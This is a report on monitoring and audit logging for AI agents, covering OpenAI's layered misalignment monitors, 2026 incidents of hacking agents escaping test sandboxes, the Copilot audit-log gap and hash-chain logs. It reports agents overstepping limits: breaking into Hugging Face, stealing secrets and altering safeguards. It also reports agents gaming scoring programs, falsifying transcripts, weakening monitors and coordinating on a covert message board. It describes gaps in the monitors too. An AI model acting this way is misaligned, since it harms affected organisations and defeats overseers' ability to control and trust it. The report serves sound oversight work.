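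OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The replays were inexact because a model can act differently in the same situation.

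The monitoring still had gaps. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had focused on the activities the company considered riskiest, which were internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning, a type of training in which models learn from rewards for their actions. Other training and use of models with tools went unmonitored.

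After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every use with tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring also covers Astra's outside customers.

By late October the system had four layers, numbered 0 to 3 in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity while it works. In layer 1, a model reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent in layer 2 reconstructs what happened. Layer 3 is a further automated investigation, the last step before human responders.

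NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds that the investigative agent can check what an evaluation was meant to test and read transcripts that no longer fit in the agent's context. Separate investigators look for security breaches and for signs of misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developers or users didn't intend. The probes' errors may be more independent of the later layers' errors, because the probes use evidence that isn't in the text. But a company that uses another firm's model through an API normally can't see the model's internal activity, so it can't add such probes.

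OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes to the next layer, to find out what the probes miss. In the million-session example, this sample would be about 49,500 sessions, nearly five times as many as the first stage flagged, but would contain an average of only 0.5 missed violations. Such a sample is useful for noticing kinds of violations that the probes often miss, but it will usually not include a rare one. Activity from frontier training runs and from employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes directly to the reviewing model without being screened by the probes.

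OpenAI grades each flag from 0 to 4 by severity. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Grade 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports flag rates from a simulation in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company.

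| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4 | None | None |

In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications arrived twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from unreviewed code, and Astra altered the safeguard that prevented this. Both users had authorised the goal, and the question was whether they had also authorised the means. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about the second case, since the user had asked for exactly what the safeguard blocked.

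These are a monitor's flags on simulated tasks, so they don't show how many violations occurred in real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI responded faster in a September case, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training,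 and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

The 30-minute target for alerts doesn't include the time before a monitoring model reads the record. For training runs and internal Codex use, the monitoring model reads the record at the end of each turn or when the agent summarises its earlier work. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

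Agents' records may become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Astra's actions are still recorded, and OpenAI expects them to be enough to expose highly destructive behaviour. But they are much weaker evidence of subtler misconduct, such as deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake. Agents can also interfere with monitoring directly, as two of OpenAI's coding agents did in October during routine tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

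### What storage and review cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varies a lot between tasks. Checks for some purposes can use much less. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers for policy violations in model outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one on the small share that looked risky. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's monitors have to follow long sequences of actions and investigate them.

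Storing the records adds to the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify customers' identities, check their credit and look for compliance risks. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive in practice. They advise logging less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more closely than, say, those that summarise meetings.

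Matching monitoring to risk makes sense, but recording less detail can leave out the evidence. Zhang and colleagues' rules, for example, couldn't interpret unlabelled clicks. Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network monitoring, where engineers may log only one packet in 1,000. That can be enough to measure traffic, but if 100 of a million sessions contained violations, a company that logged one session in 1,000 would most likely record none of them.

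A company can also reduce what it has to review by limiting what its agents can do. Snowflake cites a rule of thumb from Meta that the riskiest agents combine untrusted input, private data and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The shop's support agent had all three. If it had been unable to attach customer files to emails sent outside the shop, reviewers wouldn't have needed to look for that kind of leak.

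Human attention is harder to expand than computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Reviewing an agent's record can also require expert knowledge. A reviewer at the bank would have to decide whether an agent's credit judgement was defensible or discriminatory, and someone trained only to sort alerts may not be able to.

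Snowflake's detector now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take up to three hours a day. If the detector's precision were still 3.4%, about one of the 36 flags would be real. In OpenAI's simulation, the workload depends heavily on the cut-off. Reviewing Astra's 34 grade 3 flags at the same speed would take less than three hours, but reviewing the roughly 7,400 tasks with a lower flag would take about 615 hours.

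Asking the person who assigned the task to review an agent's actions can reduce the work for other reviewers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the monitor may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops. The user usually knows best what they asked for, so asking them is a sensible way to catch an agent that exceeds its task. It doesn't protect against a user who is misusing the agent, so those cases still need an independent reviewer.

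## How long it took to notice the agent intrusions of 2026

OpenAI extended its monitoring only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, 2026, and OpenAI connected them to the intrusion nine days later. This gap is the detection delay, the time it takes someone responsible for the system to notice a violation. It can arise because no system recorded the event or nobody analysed the record. The affected organisation may then wait even longer for someone to notify it.

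The three incidents below all happened while an organisation was testing how well AI models can hack. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

| Incident | Activity began | Organisation running the agents noticed | Delay | Affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25 | July 28 | About 3 days | By August 4 (GitHub) |
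| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | By July 13 |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 days | July 27 at the earliest |

### An alarm from network traffic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, on the morning of July 28 AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

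That hour covers only the response. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25, so detection took about three days. AISI was recording what the agents did, but no monitor checked those records during the test, so the delay came from analysing the records too late. The alert came from general security monitoring and might not have come if the agent hadn't used Tor, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and ordinary web traffic wouldn't have looked suspicious.

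The network record started the investigation, but AISI needed the transcripts to determine the extent of the problem. Automated scans and expert review of the transcripts found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because a maintainer of the open-source project had refused the code. The maintainer had no obvious way of knowing that the code came from a government test.

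### Two companies with records of the same intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion well before OpenAI did. Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's forensic timeline, reports that the agents entered the company's production systems on July 11 and that the company cut off their access on July 13. Hugging Face therefore took about two days at most to notice them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that a language model sorts the company's security telemetry, the automatic reports from its servers and networks. The alarm came from several signals the system had linked. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The disclosure doesn't say that anyone missed a weekend alert, but the change suggests that staffing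 may have caused some of the delay.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and they reconstructed the timeline in hours, when people would usually have needed days. The company had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Refusals had been useful warnings in Zhang and colleagues' test, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so they only hindered its analysis.

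Even with this log, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI publicly identified its models five days after the disclosure.

OpenAI had records from the attacking side. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, its security monitoring flagged unusual activity by internal accounts at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had flagged the activity.

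The July 19 alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which weren't part of the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders discovered the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved to a storage account outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they could put it together only by talking to each other. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role.

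The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the 2026 incidents were publicity stunts for powerful new models. The Hugging Face intrusion is unlikely to have been one, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it before OpenAI identified its agents as responsible. A victim's independent records are better evidence than an AI company's statements about itself.

### Warnings that OpenAI had already investigated

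OpenAI's monitoring had picked up related behaviour weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, security monitoring flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and found that agents were using an internal software service to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

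The agents' activity then overloaded the service on July 4 and made it unavailable. After another alert the next day, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The agents entered Hugging Face four days later.

Responders found the message board on June 27, but on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it, or did not know what it meant. Most of the delay therefore came from how people judged the alerts and how little they told each other, and more logging would have done little to fix either problem. The responders' judgement is easier to understand given that the agents' assigned task was to hack software, so a network scan would have looked much like the authorised security work that caused most of Snowflake's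 false flags.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, so OpenAI's newer rule of pausing by default after a serious alert would probably have made more difference on June 27 than an earlier alert.

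### Anthropic's search of old test runs

Anthropic discovered its incidents without an alarm, when OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted it to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. They reviewed 141,006 stored test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, four of which affected the same organisation.

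The earliest incidents dated from April. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed the open connection until the search. The transcripts already contained the evidence, so this delay also came from analysis. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have revealed the problem sooner.

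Network metadata would probably have been enough to raise an alarm here. Outbound connections were normal in AISI's test, but a test machine with no permitted internet access should never make one. A rule that flagged any such connection would have needed no conversation text and raised few false alarms. But someone would have had to think of writing it, and both companies believed the machines were already cut off from the internet.

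The six runs were about 0.004% of the 141,006, so a random 5% sample of transcripts, like OpenAI's, would have had only about a one in four chance of including any of them. Anthropic could search everything in two days partly because it knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs the search flagged wrongly or how much staff had to read themselves.

The search also depended on how long Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, those from April would have been gone by the end of May, almost two months before anyone thought to look. Keeping them was less intrusive than keeping customers' conversations, since the prompts came from a test. But the transcripts may still contain other people's data, because in the most serious incident Claude obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's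 database.

Neither of the two outside organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected the activity. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, faster than any of the AI organisations noticed what their own agents were doing, but the package had already run on 15 systems. Its removal evidently didn't lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

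### When the affected organisations were told

Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. It still hadn't reached one of them when it published its account on July 30. AISI told GitHub, where its agent had proposed the malicious code, before publishing its own account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's account to August 4, a week after the alert. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials.

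Notification may have taken much longer in another case, although its dates are unconfirmed. An OpenAI agent reportedly reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August, and the government heard about it on September 10, 84 days after the agent reached the files. If these dates are right, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice, and the government found out 10 to 40 days after that. Even 10 days is longer than the nine OpenAI needed to connect its agents to Hugging Face. The dates don't show whether recording or analysis delayed OpenAI's discovery.

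Late notification matters because the affected organisation may need its own logs to find out what happened. If it deletes logs after 30 days and is warned on day 84, it can no longer use them to check the other side's account.

### What METR reconstructed from the transcripts

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records of the Hugging Face intrusion. Two were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

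OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them to follow how the work spread. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided and passed on. Nobody could have counted the participants this way from Hugging Face's log, which recorded the attacker's actions but not the discussions behind them.

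The transcripts also contained evidence of why the agents attacked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal the answers. By then they could already produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed the program would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

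OpenAI's own report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation is more convincing because it also covers why agents that already had the answers kept going. OpenAI's figures support the part of METR's explanation about impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This comparison doesn't require believing the agents' stated reasons.

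To reconstruct what happened, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times.

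The investigators checked how complete their records were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. Some activity was missing because the agents' working environments had been reset, and some transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. Agents had also communicated through other channels. Many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12, and the investigators never learned why.

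### What the investigators could not establish

METR couldn't be sure that every transcript was accurate. In about 7% of them, agents had made the record of some of their actions inaccurate. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which overlooked a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have made the agents seem better intentioned than they were. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that METR would have noticed if it had. The participant counts are more trustworthy than the descriptions of what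 agents intended because they are easier to check against the message board.

After the incident, OpenAI blocked access to the model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't rerun it in similar situations to test their explanation of its motives. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run such tests, interview staff, and search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Stored transcripts can show what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but investigators need experiments to find out what would have changed the agents' behaviour.

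OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it says that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators when it worded and edited the report. The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, OpenAI's own investigation, and the attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure that triggered the July 19 alert. The published explanation of why OpenAI took nine days therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

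## When logs are incomplete or altered: the Microsoft 365 Copilot gap

METR's investigators knew that some of OpenAI's transcripts were incomplete or inaccurate, so they could allow for it. Microsoft did not warn organisations that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, that their audit logs could be incomplete. For about a year or more, Copilot could in some circumstances use a file's contents in an answer without the log showing which file it had read.

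On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that the log was unreliable while his company was developing a feature that used it. He argues in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the gap could occur by accident, so any organisation that used Copilot before the fix probably has an incomplete log. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

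Korman reported the gap to Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by July 10, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for August 17. It rated the vulnerability "important", a step below "critical", and issued no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Microsoft first explained that it issues CVEs only when customers must act to stay protected. The heise online article *AI assistant* notes that the company had promised a year earlier to issue them for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers need do nothing. Microsoft then cited the "important" rating. Korman accepts that this is consistent with its policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On August 14, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

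Microsoft's silence would be easier to defend if the update had removed the whole problem, but it corrected only new log entries. Customers still had old entries that they might use in an investigation or a lawsuit, and they needed to know that those were unreliable.

### What the old logs could still show

Korman describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower problem, in which the audit event existed but did not name the file. The site tested the fix and found that new events listed the files Copilot had consulted.

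The difference matters to an investigator. Suppose a company wants to know whether an employee who left for a competitor had read a product plan. Before the fix, the employee could have read the plan even if the log had no entry for it. If the narrower description is right, the company could at least search for the employee's Copilot events with no file listed. But many ordinary Copilot conversations involve no file, so most of these events would probably be innocent.

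The text of the conversations might settle the question, because Microsoft stores Copilot's answers in compliance records, separately from the audit events, and an investigator might recognise the product plan in an answer. Because of the gap in the metadata, the company would then have to read far more of the employee's conversations than it otherwise would. Copilot can open only files that the signed-in user is allowed to see, so the gap hid access to files but did not give users any additional access.

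Some of the evidence had probably expired by then. Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*. Under the shorter limit, a company that learned of the gap in August 2025 would have lost the records of about half the events since Bargury's talk. Companies that rely on the log to meet legal duties, such as those handling US medical records, may never learn who read what.

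### Agent products that the logs leave out

In February 2026 Cowork, an Anthropic agent that runs on a user's computer, had a much larger gap. Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, an unofficial guide, warned business customers that Cowork sessions were missing from all three records available to them: the audit logs, the data exports and the Compliance API, which passes activity to a customer's own security tools. MintMCP, which promotes software for closing such gaps, reports that Anthropic advised against using Cowork for regulated work. Customers could therefore learn of this gap before relying on the records.

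Anthropic has since added Cowork and Claude Code sessions to the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists what the first version still omitted, including Claude Code on the web and sessions run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Coverage therefore depended on where an employee started the agent. The API's activity feed starts recording only when a customer first switches it on, according to Anthropic's FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*. It keeps events for six years, but a company that switches it on after an incident will find no earlier activity in the feed.

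Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also had gaps in its logs. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs changed agents' settings, waited 24 hours and found that the log was missing some changes Microsoft had documented as logged. They reported four kinds of missing event in September 2025. Microsoft had fixed all four by October, but two later failed to appear consistently again. An intruder who changed an agent's settings in one of these ways might have left no trace in the log.

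A separate monitoring feed for Copilot Studio agents has documented exclusions. According to *Observability integration for Copilot Studio*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation on another site, the feed omits agents whose names are longer than 42 characters, among others. A company could lose an agent's monitoring data just by giving the agent a long, descriptive name.

### What a complete record requires

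When Copilot opens a file, the log shows a Copilot interaction but not the entry that SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, creates when a person opens a file. If the Copilot entry is incomplete, investigators may therefore have no second entry to check. It would be safer for the system that performs an action to record it. A file store supplies every file that Copilot reads, and a mail server sends every message, so each can log its actions regardless of what the agent reports.

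Korman thinks it is right not to log such access as if the employee had opened the file directly. The file store could instead record that Copilot opened it on the employee's behalf, but Copilot would need its own identity in the log. The shop's support agent in the earlier example needs one too. If the agent used employee 118's mail login, the mail server's log would show that employee 118 had sent 2,310 customers' details to a stranger, and the shop might discipline the employee.

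*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It proposes a standard log format that would give each agent an identifier that stays the same across restarts. Each entry would also record the agent's version, so that an investigator could tell whether its behaviour changed after an update. If one agent passed work to another, the log would identify both.

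An agent is a poor keeper of its own log. Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Sharif would let agents with little or no verified identity write their own entries, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. AGTP-LOG, a competing draft submitted to the IETF (2026), has the log's operator sign every entry so that an agent can't forge its own history. A gateway still misses actions that bypass it, so the mail server's record is worth keeping too.

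A complete log must also include refusals and failures. After a security scanner blocked the OpenAI model's attempt, the model disguised its next one. A log of only successful actions would omit the blocked attempt, and the disguised one might look normal. Sharif's format has separate outcomes for actions that succeed, fail, time out, need a human decision or break a rule.

The first version of the draft, from March 2026, let a recorder write every entry after the fact. Developers who had used it pointed out that such a log can't prove that anyone checked an action before it happened. The August version requires the recorder to log a refusal when it happens. For high-risk systems, it also requires one entry before any action that changes something outside the agent and another with the result. If the agent crashes in between, an investigator can still see from the first entry what the agent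 was about to do.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Someone with access to a complete log may alter it. A tamper-evident log reveals such changes using a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a very different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. SHA-256, the hash function in Sharif's draft, produces 256-bit codes, usually written as 64 characters.

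In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash of the previous hash and the new event:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new event, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

The table shows three events from the shop, with invented four-character hashes. After the recorder writes them, somebody changes the recipient in entry 2 from the outside address to Dana.

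| Entry | Original event | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export customer list | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Send file to outside address | a94b | 3f60 |
| 3 | Tell employee "Dana has the summary" | 52d8 | e817 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 3f60 for entry 2, which doesn't match the stored a94b. If the culprit replaces a94b with 3f60, entry 2 passes. But the hash of entry 3 depends on the hash of entry 2, so the auditor now gets e817 where the log has 52d8. The culprit has to replace that hash too, and if the log is longer, every hash after it.

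The hash function is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain that passes every check. The auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the original last hash, 52d8, stored somewhere the culprit couldn't reach. Digital signatures help against an intruder who lacks the signing key, but they may not help against a company that rewrites its own log, because the company could hold the key.

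### Proving one entry among a million

To prove to an outsider that a single early entry in a chain leads to the final hash, a company has to supply all the events after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four events, it combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another, then combines the two results into a single hash called the root.

Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to check the third event. The company supplies that event, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor hashes the third event, combines the result with the fourth event's hash, then combines that with the hash of the first two and compares the answer with the root. The proof needs two hashes, one for each level of the tree.

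Each extra level doubles the number of events the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 events, so proving that a tree of a million events contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't need to see the other events, which protects the people recorded in them.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines both methods in a prototype for agents. The prototype links events in a chain and builds a tree for every 100 of them. It then hashes each tree's root with the result from the previous batch and publishes the outcome on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The events' text stays off the ledger. The company encrypts each event with a separate key, so it can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the other 97 in the batch. However, anyone who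 obtains the batch key can read all 100.

The researchers tested the layers on 10,000 artificial events. They changed entries at ten positions and created a second version of the history, as a company might do to show different people different logs.

| Log | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Changed entries detected | Second histories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
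| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With published roots | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The chain missed the change to the final entry because the only hash each entry stores in this design is its predecessor's, so nothing protects the last entry until another follows. The perfect scores follow mostly from the mathematics and depend on the auditor having the right roots to compare with. The overhead figures are more useful to a company. The median time doesn't reflect the slowest step, preparing each batch for publication, which takes about 30 milliseconds. A million sessions with seven entries each would add roughly 40 minutes of computing and 1.7 gigabytes of storage, which is very little compared with having a language model read the same sessions.

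Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, at the fees the researchers assumed. Most companies probably don't need either network. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten for internal audits, and a blockchain only for disputes between parties who haven't agreed on someone to trust. Even with a blockchain, an intruder who takes over the recorder can rewrite the events since the last publication, which could be up to 100 seconds of history at one event per second, and nobody can trust the entries written after the takeover.

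### Privacy and cost in the draft format

The IETF hasn't adopted Sharif's format as a standard. It lists the draft as an individual submission, and the current version expires in February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The format links entries in a hash chain, with optional signatures. Sharif estimates that each signed entry takes about 2 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, so the seven million entries above would take nearly four hours. An independent timestamp, which proves that an entry existed by a certain time, adds another 50 to 200 milliseconds.

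To protect privacy, the format bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores hashes of them. An investigator who opened the shop's log would see a hash instead of the recipient's address. The investigator could use the hash to confirm a suspected address if they knew exactly how the rest of the tool call was written, but couldn't use it to recover an unknown one. To detect the violation, the shop would have to keep the text in a separate system, which Sharif allows.

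Hashing also protects short or predictable text less well than it seems to. Anyone who sees the hash of a yes-or-no answer can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The draft states that hashed entries may still contain personal data, and tells companies to be able to find and erase them.

Erasing an entry breaks the chain, so the format replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash and includes a reason for the deletion. Software that checks the chain then accepts the break. This is a reasonable compromise, but a company could delete an embarrassing entry and falsely claim that somebody had asked for their data to be erased. An auditor would see that an entry had been deleted, but would need evidence of the request to verify the reason.

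### What an intact log can leave out

A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the Copilot gap. The file names would already have been missing when the entries were hashed, so the incomplete entries would have passed every check. A false entry would also pass, such as a record by the shop's agent that it mailed Dana when it actually mailed a stranger. Published hashes could have assured METR that nobody had altered OpenAI's transcripts afterwards, but not that the transcripts were accurate when they were written.

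Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder doesn't guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, the numbering has no gap to reveal the omission. They suggest, but haven't built, a version that runs the gateway in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make it harder for a company to disable the recorder secretly.

A second, independent record is a more practical check. Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log, one controlled by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing them regularly. This catches later changes, but if both copies come from the same recorder, both lack whatever it missed. Comparing the agent's log with the mail server's list of sent messages would catch more of these omissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends letting people inspect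 what an agent did on their behalf. The person who assigned a task may be the first to notice that a step is missing.

Organisations can also perform a known action and check whether it appears in the log, which is how Datadog found its missing events. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, recommends a similar test with a harmless prompt when Microsoft's records lack the text of a conversation. If 300 random test actions all appear in the log, the share of missing events is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for missed violations. This bound applies only to actions like those tested, and an employee with something to hide would look for a kind of request the tests left out.

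## The 2026 dispute over keeping business customers' prompts for 30 days

In June 2026 Anthropic refused to offer zero data retention (ZDR) for its newest and most capable models. It required business customers who had ZDR to let their conversations be stored for 30 days. Banks, law firms and others objected. By the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced systems in which the customer controls the records and automated software searches them for misuse.

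### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it applies to Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5, which is Claude Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for other models but had to turn on retention wherever they used the new ones. Nothing changed for customers without ZDR.

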